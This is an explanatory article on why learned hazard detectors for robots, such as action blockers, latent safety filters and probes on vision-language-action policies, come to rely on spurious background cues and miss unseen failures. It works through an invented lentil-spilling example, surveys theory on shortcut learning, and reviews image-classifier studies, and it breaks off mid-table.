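# Spurious background cues in learned hazard detectors, and how well the detectors flag unseen failures in robots

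## What is a learned hazard detector, and when is a cue spurious?

A learned hazard detector is a function that marks a robot's current state, or its ongoing attempt at a task, as unsafe or failing. Roboticists often call it a failure detector. Engineers fit it to labelled examples instead of writing it by hand. Its input is usually a camera image or the internal activations of a neural network that processes such images, and when it fires, the robot can stop, back off or call a person. The approach suits hazards that people recognise easily but can't easily define in terms of pixels and joint angles, such as a spilled bag. Because the detector is fitted to examples, it can also come to depend on whatever else the hazardous examples had in common, such as the surface they took place on. A detector that does this can score well in testing but miss hazards elsewhere.

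In an invented example, a robot arm in a test kitchen moves open bags of lentils from a table to a shelf. The engineers record 1,000 attempts across two tables, one dark and one pale, and 200 end in a spill. Most of the spills come from careless lifts that the engineers staged during a week when the arm happened to be working at the dark table.

| | Dark table | Pale table | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
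| Spill | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No spill | 40 | 760 | 800 |

Lentils outside the bag make a state hazardous here, so they are the core feature. The colour of the table is a spurious feature because it correlates with the hazard label in these recordings but need not do so in another kitchen. Suppose that training produces a detector that flags every attempt at a dark table and ignores the lentils. Its recall, the share of real hazards that it flags, is 180 out of 200, or 90%. Its false alarm rate, the share of safe cases that it flags, is 40 out of 800, or 5%. Its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is 0.925, where random guessing would score 0.5. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen safe case, with ties counting half. A test set from the same recordings would give the same three figures, apart from sampling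 noise.

The detector catches none of the 20 spills at the pale table. To expose such gaps, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, group examples by each combination of label and spurious attribute and report the highest error in any group. The natural counterpart for hazards is worst-group recall, the lowest recall among all the backgrounds or conditions tested separately. Because the detector misses every spill at the pale table, its worst-group recall in the lentil kitchen is zero.

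### Blocking a dangerous action

The simplest design judges one action at a time. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) placed a program between a reinforcement learning agent, which learns from trial, error and reward, and its environment. A person supplies a function that takes a state and a proposed action and returns 1 for "block" or 0 for "allow". In a grid world with lava pits, an agent about to step into the lava stays where it is and receives a reward of −200 or lower, which makes it less likely to try again. The paper also proves that if the person's estimate of each action's long-run value is never wrong by more than β, there is a blocking rule that never blocks the best action and never allows an action whose value is more than 4β below the best. The proof requires that accuracy in every state. A learned function that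 is accurate at one table and useless at the other has a β too large for the bound to be useful.

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) replaced the hand-written function with a classifier called the Blocker. For about four and a half hours, a human overseer watched an agent play a slowed-down Atari game and blocked every catastrophic action. The program recorded each state-action pair and whether the human had blocked it, and a convolutional network then learned to imitate those decisions from the screen images. The network gives each action a score between 0 and 1, and the Blocker replaces any action that scores above a threshold with a safe one. Since a miss does more harm than a needless block, *Trial without Error* recommends starting with a very low threshold and raising it only until the agent can learn the game. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe in Pong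 and Space Invaders, where the chosen catastrophes were simple. In Road Runner, the rate of deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001. The paper also points out that the agent keeps learning after the human has left, so the states and actions that reach the Blocker drift away from those the human labelled, a problem for every detector of this kind.

In the lentil kitchen, a blocker would receive the camera image and the proposed motion, and would block a motion such as a fast upward pull on the closed end of the bag. This works for catastrophes that a last-moment correction can still avert. Saunders and colleagues call these "locally avoidable" and restricted their experiments to them. Losing a point in Pong is often not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake happened hundreds of frames earlier. A spill is not locally avoidable either once the lentils have begun to slide.

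### The latent safety filter

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a detector for states of the second kind. Its latent safety filter is built on a world model, a network with an encoder and a transition model. The encoder compresses images and joint readings into an internal "latent" state z, and the transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.

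A person first labels recorded images as safe or failed. A small classifier ℓ then assigns each latent state a number, which should be positive for safe states and negative for failed ones. Training minimises this loss:

L = (mean over safe images of max(0, δ − ℓ(z))) + (mean over failed images of max(0, δ + ℓ(z)))

The margin δ is positive. A safe image adds nothing to the loss once its score reaches δ, and a failed image adds nothing once its score drops to −δ. Without the margin, a classifier that output zero for every image would have zero loss. The failure set consists of all latent states with ℓ(z) < 0. The formula does not include the cause of a failure, so with one image per attempt, a classifier that gave −δ to every dark table and +δ to every pale one would have zero loss on 940 of the 1,000 invented attempts.

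The failure set covers only failures that are already visible. To find the states that lead there whatever the robot does, Nakamura and colleagues compute a value function V, which satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)] }

where z′ is the predicted state after action a and E averages over the world model's predictions. Unrolled over time, and leaving randomness aside, V(z) is the lowest safety score that the robot would pass through if it always chose the best action open to it. Where V(z) is negative, even the best effort ends in the failure set, and these states make up the unsafe set. The equation comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that ordinarily requires the equations of motion or a faithful simulator, and the world model stands in for both. An exact solution is out of reach when z has hundreds of dimensions. The authors therefore approximate V by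 reinforcement learning inside the world model's own predictions, with a discount factor that makes the repeated updates converge.

A simulated task shows how much the two sets can differ. A robot arm had to pull a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one bad sequence of actions, the classifier marked only step 28 as a failure, by which point they had fallen. The value function was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks were beginning to tip.

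At run time the filter takes the action that a controller or a human operator proposes, predicts one step ahead, and allows the action if V(z′) exceeds a small threshold (0.3 on the real arm). Otherwise it substitutes an action from a second policy trained to steer away from failure. The lentil kitchen is modeled on the hardware experiment, in which a real arm handles an open bag of Skittles. The training data held 1,000 trajectories of random motion, 150 careful lifts and 150 spills, all with a red bag on a wooden tabletop. Later tests of the filter used a black cloth and other bags.

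A spurious cue in ℓ carries over into V. If ℓ is positive for every state at the pale table, V is positive there too, and the filter never intervenes, however many lentils have spilled. If ℓ is negative for every state at the dark table, the filter overrides every action. Nakamura and colleagues write that even a perfectly solved value function would offer assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier, and that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict.

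The encoder also limits what a filter can detect. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can end up with the same latent state, which leaves a filter on that latent unable to tell them apart. If engineers calibrate the filter so that it rarely accepts a failure, it also rejects the safe state. The same paper sorts existing designs by where they use the safety labels. The labels can train a classifier on top of a frozen world model, as on the Skittles arm, or a projector that reshapes the frozen latent, or they can be part of the world model's own training loss. The last option at least trains the encoder to keep whatever correlates with the labels, which may be the lentils or the table. Other filters have no fixed failure set. *AnySafe* (2025) trains on constraint images sampled from the world model's data,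 so that an image can specify at run time what the robot should avoid.

### Reading the policy's own features

The third design takes its input from inside the robot's controller rather than from the camera image. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a large network that maps images and an instruction such as "put the bag on the shelf" to robot actions. *SAFE* (2025) attaches a small detector, or probe, to such a policy without altering it. At each step the probe receives a vector e of activations from the policy's last layer, just before the policy turns them into an action. *SAFE* motivates this design with a plot of these vectors for one policy on ten simulated tasks. Vectors from failing attempts clustered in one region regardless of task, and one attempt's vectors moved into that region after the robot dropped a pot.

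The paper tries two versions of the probe. In one, a small network g scores each step separately, a sigmoid function σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1, and the failure score at step t is the running total:

s(t) = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

The loss adds t − s(t) at every step of a failed attempt and s(t) at every step of a successful one, so training raises the totals for failures and lowers them for successes. The other version uses an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory of earlier steps, and trains its score (between 0 and 1) with cross-entropy loss.

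Both versions need only one label per attempt, 1 for failure and 0 for success, which saves a great deal of labelling because nobody has to mark when things went wrong. But the first second of a failed lift then counts as a failure too, even though the lentils are still in the bag. The colour of the table can account for that label from the first frame, before the core feature can.

*SAFE* sets its alarm threshold by conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out data to place the threshold so that a chosen error rate holds for new cases, provided they come from the same distribution as the held-out data. In *SAFE* the held-out data are scores from successful attempts, and the threshold at each time step is a mean score for successful attempts plus a band. If the engineers choose an error rate of 10%, at most 10% of new successful attempts should ever cross the threshold. This limits false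 alarms but doesn't guarantee what share of failures the probe will catch.

The main alternative to all three designs is novelty detection. A novelty detector flags inputs that are unlike the training data, whether or not they are hazardous, so it needs no examples of failure. It may flag a clean lift over a checked tablecloth and miss a spill that resembles the training data. *SAFE* argues that equating "unseen" with "failed" is too restrictive for VLA policies, which often face tasks outside their training data and sometimes succeed at them.

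### When a cue counts as spurious

In the lentil example, table colour is easy to classify as spurious. For photographs of objects, *Salient ImageNet* (2021) counts a visual attribute as core if it is always part of the object's definition, as limbs are for a dog, and as spurious if it only tends to appear with the object. This distinction is harder to apply to hazards, because a hazard is often a relation between things, such as a cup and the edge of a counter, and the background can be one of those things. If the dark table in the example also had a slick top, bags would slide on it, and the surface would be part of the hazard even though its colour was not.

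*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines spurious correlations relative to the task. Someone decides which input features are relevant to solving the task as intended, and any correlation between the label and another input feature is spurious, even if it is perfect. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on such a correlation. The survey distinguishes two origins. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water, since waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds do. Others are artefacts of data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the pictures of one class. The dark table is an artefact of scheduling, and the engineers could remove the correlation by staging equal numbers of careless lifts at both tables. Faithful sampling would not remove a correlation that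 exists in the world, such as the one between wet floors and bathrooms.

Statisticians call a correlation spurious if it is not causal, but few machine learning researchers use this stricter definition. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found 12 that relied on causality. Far more relied on whether a correlation generalises to new data (126) or is relevant to the task (104), and others on whether it does harm (80) or whether a human would use it (53), with some papers counted more than once. A correlation that is not causal can still be useful. For example, tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so either one helps to predict the other.

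Bell and Wang complain that researchers who appeal to generalisation rarely specify which data a model should generalise to, and that no model can generalise to all data. The complaint is fair, and for a robot it means that the engineers have to list the tables, lamps and camera positions the robot will encounter. A cue is spurious relative to that list if it can change while the danger stays the same.

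A detector may respond somewhat to a spurious feature without much harm, since people use context too. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, treats this as a problem when the cue alone is enough to trigger a prediction although the object is absent. In the kitchen, such a detector would raise an alarm at every dark table. The reverse error is usually worse for a hazard detector. Without the cue, it raises no alarm even when the lentils are all over the counter.

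### Changed scenes and new kinds of failure

The lentil robot may face two kinds of unfamiliar situation. The first is a known hazard in a changed scene, where the background, lighting or camera view was absent from training, such as the same spill on white marble. The second is a new kind of failure in a known scene, meaning an unsafe configuration with no example in the training data, such as the arm's elbow knocking a drinking glass off the original dark table. Both can occur together, as when the glass falls from the marble.

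A detector's output should stay the same in a changed scene, although most of the pixels differ, but it should change in response to a new kind of failure that no label ever marked. A detector that found loose lentils on any surface would pass every changed-scene test and still miss the glass.

A spurious cue can also make a detector appear to recognize new kinds of failure. A detector that flags every dark table will flag the falling glass if engineers stage the accident at the dark table. Its recall on this new failure would be perfect there, but it would miss the same accident at the marble counter. Safe attempts at the dark table would reveal the problem, because the detector would flag those too. Recall on new failures therefore means little without the false alarm rate from the same scene.

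A detector that passes two tests separately can still fail when their conditions are combined. Suppose the engineers add a novelty detector, and it flags the falling glass at the old table because everything else in the image is familiar. On marble, every image is unfamiliar, so the alarm sounds all day. The engineers raise the threshold until the alarm stops, and the detector may then miss the falling glass too.

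Some published experiments cover more than one case. *SAFE* holds out whole tasks, such as 3 of the 13 on its real robot. A held-out task brings a new instruction and often new objects, but the robot may still fail in a familiar way, such as missing a grasp or dropping something. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, observe that the seen and unseen simulated tasks in *SAFE* came from the same distribution, and they keep their training and calibration data separate from the deployment conditions. Their simulated tests with added distractor objects are close to a pure change of scene, because the target, action and goal stay the same. Their tests on a real arm combine clutter and altered lighting with new objects and new tasks, so a single score covers several cases.

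Changing the scene can also cause new failures by itself. Rajaprakash and colleagues rerun the policy under each altered condition instead of editing old recordings, because the policy reacts to the altered image and may move differently. A pale counter, for example, might lead the arm to grasp the bag somewhere it never had before. The experimenter therefore needs to know what went wrong, not only what was altered, to tell which case a test belongs to.

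It also matters which network a test scene is new to. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) defines novelty relative to the safety filter, and notes that its test scenes probably resemble data the underlying vision-language model had already trained on. It tests changes in block colour and block shape separately, and the colours absent from the filter's training include yellow and purple. The filter's features come from the vision-language model, which has very likely trained on many images of yellow objects, so a pass on yellow blocks is weak evidence about how the filter would handle a scene new to both networks.

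## Why does training make a classifier use the background?

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters to reduce its average error on recorded examples, so when the recordings are biased, using the table can be statistically correct. But networks also depend on the background even when the core feature alone would predict every training label, and most of the theory is about why they do.

### When the table is the better cue

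Suppose the detector in the lentil kitchen now labels single frames, half of which show a hazard. The dark table appears in 95% of hazard frames and 5% of safe ones. The visible spill cue is right in 90% of the frames in each class, because the gripper hides the lentils in one hazard frame out of ten and a shadow looks like a spill in one safe frame out of ten. The two cues are independent within each class.

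Because the classes are equally frequent, the odds of a hazard start at 1. Each cue multiplies the odds by its frequency in hazard frames divided by its frequency in safe frames. A visible spill multiplies them by 0.90/0.10 = 9, and a pale table by 0.05/0.95 = 1/19. A spill on a pale table therefore has odds of 9 × 1/19 = 0.47, or a probability of 0.32.

| Frame | Odds of hazard | Probability | Flag at 0.5? | Flag at 0.3? |
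|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spill visible, dark table | 171 | 0.99 | Yes | Yes |
| No spill visible, dark table | 2.1 | 0.68 | Yes | Yes |
| Spill visible, pale table | 0.47 | 0.32 | No | Yes |
| No spill visible, pale table | 0.006 | 0.006 | No | No |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags every dark-table frame and no others. It makes the fewest errors on these data, but it labels a plainly visible spill on a pale table safe. Its overall accuracy is 95% and its recall on pale tables is zero. A classifier that used only the spill cue would be 90% accurate at either table, so an engineer who compared the two on held-out recordings would pick the wrong one. More recordings from the same kitchen wouldn't help, because 0.32 is the true probability of a spill when the cue appears at a pale table.

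Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises recall on pale tables from zero to 90%. The false alarm rate in training rises from 5% to 14.5%, because the detector now also flags the tenth of safe pale-table frames in which something looks like a spill (5% + 0.10 × 95%). The lower threshold is worth using if a miss is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm, which is surely true of most hazards. But the score still depends on the table, so this detector would flag every safe frame in a kitchen with only dark tables. The threshold needed to catch spills on pale tables also depends on how common hazards are. If only one frame in a hundred showed a hazard, the odds for a spill on a pale table would fall by a factor of 99, and the threshold would have to be below 0.005 to catch it.

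When the two cues disagree here, the table determines the prediction because it is the more reliable cue. If it appeared in 85% of hazard frames and 15% of safe ones, a spill on a pale table would have odds of 1.6 of being a hazard, and the best classifier would flag it. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) say existing theory already explains this kind of failure, because a classifier that maximises accuracy has to use the spurious feature when the core feature only partly predicts the label. They point out that classifiers also fail on tasks where an object's shape fully determines its label. In those tasks, the odds calculation gives the classifier no reason to use the background.

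### Simplicity bias

One explanation is that training finds simple features first and then gains little from finding others. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures simplicity by counting the straight pieces in a decision boundary. A feature is simpler if fewer pieces are needed to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature alone. It needs one piece if a single cut-off separates the classes, and four if the classes alternate in five bands along the feature.

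Shah and colleagues built datasets in which one simple feature and many complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. After training a network, they randomised the values of some features to break their link to the label. The network's accuracy fell to chance when they randomised the simple feature, but did not change when they randomised all the complex ones. The same happened with 249 complex features. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones, so the complex features were not too hard to learn. Shah and colleagues also prove that, for a one-hidden-layer network on a stylised version of the data, gradient descent puts nearly all the useful weight on the simple feature.

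In a further experiment, closer to the hazard problem, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while every complex feature still predicted it perfectly. Because the networks continued to use the simple feature alone, their test accuracy was about 95%. A classifier that minimised error would have used the complex features, so the bias reduced accuracy even on data from the training distribution.

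Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious features in real data are simple, but their proof and experiments concern datasets that they designed. The kitchen example seems to fit the hypothesis, because a single cut-off in average brightness separates a dark table from a pale one, whereas loose lentils can lie anywhere in the frame and in any arrangement. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) attributes the reliance on semi-synthetic data to the lack of a general definition of a feature. It rigorously defines the bias, though only for networks with one hidden layer. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) offers another measure that applies to high-dimensional inputs such as image backgrounds. It ties simplicity to the largest eigenvalue of the spurious feature's covariance, which is large when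 most of the feature's variation lies along one direction. A background that only switches between dark and pale would fit that description.

### Geometric and statistical skews

Nagarajan and colleagues designed "easy-to-learn" tasks to remove every complication that could explain why a classifier uses the spurious feature. In these tasks, the core feature predicts the label perfectly, its distribution never changes, and a linear boundary is enough to separate the classes. The spurious feature takes only two values in training (+1 and −1 in the main theorem) and is independent of the core feature within each class. It agrees with the label with probability p, where p is at least 0.5 but below 1.

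The max-margin classifier is the linear classifier with the smallest weights among those that put every training example on the correct side of the boundary with a margin of at least 1. Gradient descent on the usual losses approaches this classifier if it runs for long enough on data that a linear boundary can separate. In the simplest version of the task, where the core feature, like the spurious one, takes only two values, the max-margin classifier gives the spurious feature no weight, however strongly that feature correlates with the label. The correlation alone therefore does not explain the failure.

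Real images differ from this toy case in that separating more of them requires larger weights, probably because a larger sample contains more of the rare and difficult examples. Translated to the kitchen, a few of the many dark-table spills will be almost invisible, and a classifier that used only the lentils would need large weights to get those right. If the table handles the majority of frames, the lentil weights have to handle only the exceptions, and a small set of exceptions contains few difficult ones. The second solution has smaller weights overall, so it is the one that max-margin training selects. Nagarajan and colleagues call this the geometric skew. If r is the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all examples, the weight w on the spurious feature satisfies

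1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

As the exceptions become rarer, r approaches 0 and w approaches 1. When r is below 1/16, w must exceed 0.5. Flipping the spurious feature then lowers the margin by 2w, which is more than 1, so examples with a margin of 1 are misclassified. When r is close to 1, w must be close to 0.

The second problem, the statistical skew, comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time. At the start of training all examples have about the same loss, so the first steps increase w in proportion to 2p − 1, the fraction of agreeing examples minus the fraction of disagreeing ones, which is 0.9 for p = 0.95. Later steps can undo this increase, but only slowly, because the gradients have shrunk by then. Even in data without a geometric skew, the spurious feature's influence relative to the core feature's falls only as 1/ln t, where t is training time, and it falls more slowly for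 larger p. Halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand units to a million.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of an image set, one in which the spurious feature agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the geometry stayed the same, but networks trained on the duplicated data depended more on the spurious feature. A robot's camera similarly records many nearly identical frames of each attempt. Training on 300 frames of one staged spill may therefore strengthen the statistical skew while adding little information about spills, though the experiment used digits and photographs, not robot video.

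The paper shows that, in its easy tasks, linear models do not rely on the spurious feature when neither skew is present. It claims much less about real tasks, where it concludes that deep networks will also fail in other ways and that no single mechanism explains every failure. The theory also takes as given the observation that weights grow with sample size.

### Larger models and regularisation

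An overparameterised model has enough parameters to fit every training label, including labels that its main features get wrong. It fits those by memorising the examples, using incidental noise that identifies each one. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. Among 1,000 frames from the odds example, the table predicts the wrong label in about 50 and the spill cue in about 100. A large network that uses the table therefore has about half as many frames to memorise as one that uses the spill cue. It scores perfectly in training even though it has learned nothing general about pale tables.

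One study trained models on 3,000 synthetic examples, 90% of which had a spurious attribute that agreed with the label. The core features were much noisier than the spurious ones. The study gave each group equal total weight in training, a standard correction for imbalance. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, whereas very large models levelled off at around 55%, worse than guessing, even though their average error was lower. Two photographic datasets showed the same trend. The correction fails for large models because, once a linear model can separate all the examples, reweighting them doesn't change the max-margin solution that training approaches.

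Larger models do worse on the worst group only under certain conditions. When Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups or made the spurious feature less informative, larger models did better on the worst group. Their theorem, which puts the worst-group error of a large linear model at two thirds or more, assumes that at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples follow the spurious pattern. Without reweighting, small and large models both did badly on the worst group, so choosing a smaller network would not by itself have fixed the detector.

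Bombari and Mondelli analyse ordinary, unweighted training. In their setup, the label depends only on the core feature, apart from noise, and the spurious feature is correlated with the core one. They measure reliance on the spurious feature by pairing each background with an unrelated foreground and computing the covariance between the trained model's output and the label that originally went with the background. This covariance is zero for a model that uses only the foreground.

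Linear regression without regularisation has an expected reliance of zero when there are enough examples to determine the weights. Adding a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of squared weights, favours some reliance on the table because two moderate weights on correlated features incur a smaller penalty than one large weight. Suppose the core feature equals the label, its correlation with the table is 0.9, and the penalty is 0.1 times the sum of squared weights. With unlimited data, the best weights are 0.725 on the core feature and 0.225 on the table, although the table adds no information about the label. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty that minimises test loss on the training distribution lies in a range where reliance is positive and still rising with the penalty. An engineer who tunes the penalty on recordings from the same kitchen will therefore choose one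 that makes the model depend partly on the table.

Bombari and Mondelli also show that, in a model that feeds the input through random nonlinear features, overparameterisation acts like a regularisation penalty, which links model size to spurious reliance even without reweighting. Stronger regularisation can still help. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, it improved the worst-group error of large reweighted models. The penalty limited memorisation in those experiments, whereas in Bombari and Mondelli's setting it spreads weight across correlated features. Bombari and Mondelli's proofs cover Gaussian data and linear or random-feature models, with numerical checks on images.

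### Availability

The background often fills most of the frame, while a spill may cover a few hundred pixels. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how well it predicts the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They generated data from two hidden features and varied the two properties independently. Scaling up one feature's contribution to the input made it more available, and passing the other feature through extra nonlinear layers made that feature less available.

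Some use of a correlated feature can be optimal, so bias here means relying on it more than the best possible classifier for the same data does. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer were biased in this sense. They preferred a less predictive feature to a core feature that was right 90% of the time if the less predictive one was sufficiently more available, and deeper networks were more biased. In synthetic images where the colour of a circle and the colour of a square each predicted the label, a standard image network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was less predictive. The same kind of network also relied on photographic backgrounds more than their predictive value justified.

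The accompanying theory covers two-layer networks and uses the neural tangent kernel, a function that describes how a training step on one input changes the output on another. In a network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), the feature with the larger a·μ has more influence, where a is the feature's amplification and μ increases with its predictivity. A core feature that is right 95% of the time has μ = 1.64, and a background that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04, so the background dominates once its amplification is about 1.6 times the core feature's. Linear networks show no such bias in this analysis. These results depend on approximations, including the assumption that examples of each class vary little around their average, and the difference between the two features first appears in the ninth derivative of the paper's sensitivity measure. The experiments are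 therefore better evidence than the theorem for the size of the effect.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) drops the assumption of small variation and reaches a different result for linear networks. It models the data as clusters, with large clusters for examples that follow the spurious pattern and small ones for exceptions. The network's error splits into components that shrink as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, t is time and λ is the component's eigenvalue. Components aligned with large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner.

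The frames from the odds example would form two large clusters, dark-table hazards and pale-table safe frames, with 47.5% of the frames each, and two small clusters, pale-table hazards and dark-table safe frames, with 2.5% each. Suppose the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other at distance 1 from the origin, and the variance within each cluster is 0.1 in every direction. The eigenvalues are then 0.575 for the large clusters and 0.125 for the small ones. When the error on a large-cluster component has fallen to 1% of its starting value, the error on a small-cluster component is still at 37% of its starting value.

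Training for longer does not close the gap. Under squared-error loss, the final weight for a cluster with share π is π/(0.1 + π), which gives 0.83 for the large clusters and 0.20 for the small ones. With these weights, the detector would miss about 1.5% of spills at the dark table and 30% at the pale one. If all four clusters were the same size, it would miss about 6% at each. If the variance were close to zero, all the weights would be close to 1 and cluster size would hardly matter, which is why Lim and colleagues call the small-variation assumption risky.

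They also argue that earlier work put too much emphasis on the max-margin bias as a main cause of shortcut learning, because large clusters can keep their influence even when training penalises large margins. The proofs are for linear networks, but experiments with a small ReLU network and a standard image network support extending the result to nonlinear ones. The results suggest that replacing a deep hazard detector with a linear probe on a policy's internal features will not reliably stop it from relying on the background, because a linear model can avoid the availability bias that Hermann and colleagues describe and still neglect rare combinations of hazard and background.

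### How hazard recordings acquire spurious features

All of these mechanisms need a feature that correlates with the label in the recordings, and robot data contain many. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, compared the images in 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of robot demonstrations, with those in ordinary vision datasets. Each robot dataset was far less diverse. Even DROID, a recent collection designed for variety, was several orders of magnitude less diverse than the vision datasets on their measure. The robot datasets also barely overlapped in appearance. Xing and colleagues attribute the low diversity partly to the difficulty of changing scenes and viewpoints between recordings. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, name cost as a reason for limited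 backgrounds, textures and lighting.

Xing and colleagues also derive how strongly two factors become linked when engineers pool two equal-sized batches that share no values of either factor. The normalised mutual information between the factors, which is 0 for independence and 1 for a perfect link, is 4/(C + 4), where C is the sum of the entropies of both factors within both batches, in bits. For example, one batch might hold only spills at dark tables and the other only clean lifts at pale tables. If nothing varies within a batch, C is 0 and the link is perfect. If each batch has four equally common kinds of spill or lift and four equally common tables, C is 8 and the link falls to a third. Recording both batches at the same tables lowers the paper's upper bound on the link to a fifth, even if every spill still differs from every clean lift.

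Both papers study the policies that control robots, so we can only infer that hazard recordings have the same weaknesses or worse ones. The inference is fairly safe given how engineers obtain those recordings.

Failures are rare, so a dataset may hold only a few dozen. If each of 40 recorded spills has a 5% chance of being at a pale table, the expected number at pale tables is two, and there is a 13% chance of none. Irrelevant features can also match the hazard label by chance. With only ten spills, about one of 1,000 unrelated visual features, each present in half of all frames, will appear in every spill. Staging failures solves the shortage but tends to concentrate them in one place and one session, with one person arranging the props. The classifier can then learn to associate hazards with the afternoon light or a roll of paper towels kept nearby for cleaning.

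Labelling after the event adds cues that result from the failure or from the recording procedure. These cues are plausible given how such data are collected, but none of the studies above measured them in hazard detectors. Elapsed time is probably the easiest to overlook. Suppose successful lifts end within 25 seconds, while failed ones run until a 60-second limit. Every frame after the 25th second then belongs to a failure. A detector with a memory of earlier steps could flag the last 35 seconds of each failed attempt, with no false alarms in the recordings, without using any information about the lentils. In use, it would flag any careful lift that took more than 25 seconds, and it would flag a spill only long after the bag had tipped.

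A stopped arm can also become a spurious cue. If an operator presses the stop button as soon as the lentils start to slide, and an annotator marks the rest of the recording as hazardous, most hazard frames show a motionless arm. The detector may then have excellent recall in testing but raise no alarm in a kitchen where nobody is there to press the button. An operator's hand reaching in to catch the bag creates a similar correlation with the hazard label. Human blocking of the kind that Saunders and colleagues recorded is less prone to this problem because the person judges each action before the robot carries it out, although the person's choice of when to intervene can have its own patterns.

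In the Skittles recordings, the table was the same for clean lifts and spills, so its colour could not have predicted the label. But the recordings did not train the classifier to recognise a spill on any other surface.

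## What has been shown in image classifiers?

Most of the direct evidence that classifiers depend on the background comes from photographs of animals and everyday objects. An experimenter can keep the object in a photograph and change its surroundings, which is hard to do with a robot failure such as a spilling bag. The best-known experiments date from 2018 to 2020, and better networks have since replaced the ones they tested. Their results show how large the problem could be at the time but don't predict how a current model would score.

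### Animals at new camera sites

A camera trap stays in one place and takes pictures when it senses heat or motion, so the background barely changes between pictures. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used camera-trap images to test how well a classifier works when the background does change. The dataset had 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest, with each image labelled as one of 15 animal classes or as empty. The researchers trained a network on images taken on even-numbered days at ten sites, then tested it on images from odd-numbered days at those sites and on images from nine sites not used in training. All the sites were in one region and had much the same species, so testing at a new site changed the scene without introducing a new set of animals.

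The network misclassified 19.06% of non-empty images at familiar sites and 41.04% at new ones. The two test sets had a similar overall mix of species, so a shift in species frequencies probably doesn't explain the difference. Adding more pictures from the familiar sites hardly helped. When the experiment was run on cropped animals, quadrupling the images per training site raised accuracy at new sites only from 80.6% to 83.4%. The paper's trend lines, which fit the data loosely, suggest that a class needed about 10,000 training examples to reach the error rate at new sites that 500 examples gave at familiar ones.

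Cropping each image to a box around the animal closed about half of the gap in error between familiar and new sites, less than expected if the background were the whole cause. Error fell to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones, shrinking the difference from 22 points to 11. The remaining gap may come partly from the background left inside the box, but a new site can also bring a different camera, infrared light instead of a white flash, and animals at other distances. The experiment therefore measures the effect of changing the whole scene, and the share due to reliance on the background is unknown.

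Locating an animal carried over better than naming it. For detectors that had to draw a box around the animal, mean average precision (a score that combines recall with the share of boxes that are correct) fell from about 77% to 71%. When the most confident frame stood for each burst of pictures, the loss was less than one point. This is mildly encouraging for hazard detectors that have a simple task, such as checking whether there are loose lentils anywhere. But when the threshold was low enough for 95% recall, only 1% of the boxes were correct. A hazard detector has to run at high recall, and a person would soon switch off one that raised so many false alarms.

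In practice, new backgrounds and unfamiliar species often appear together. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes falls "catastrophically" in a new region for both reasons. They propose keeping a general animal detector and training a new species classifier on a small set of local labels. *WildIng* (2026) presents a model designed to carry over between regions, and tests it on the 2018 photographs and a collection from the Serengeti.

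### Birds on the wrong background

To isolate the background, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. Seabirds and waterfowl counted as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water scenes showed an ocean or a lake, and the land scenes showed forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class received the matching background. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) lists the resulting counts:

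| | Land background | Water background |
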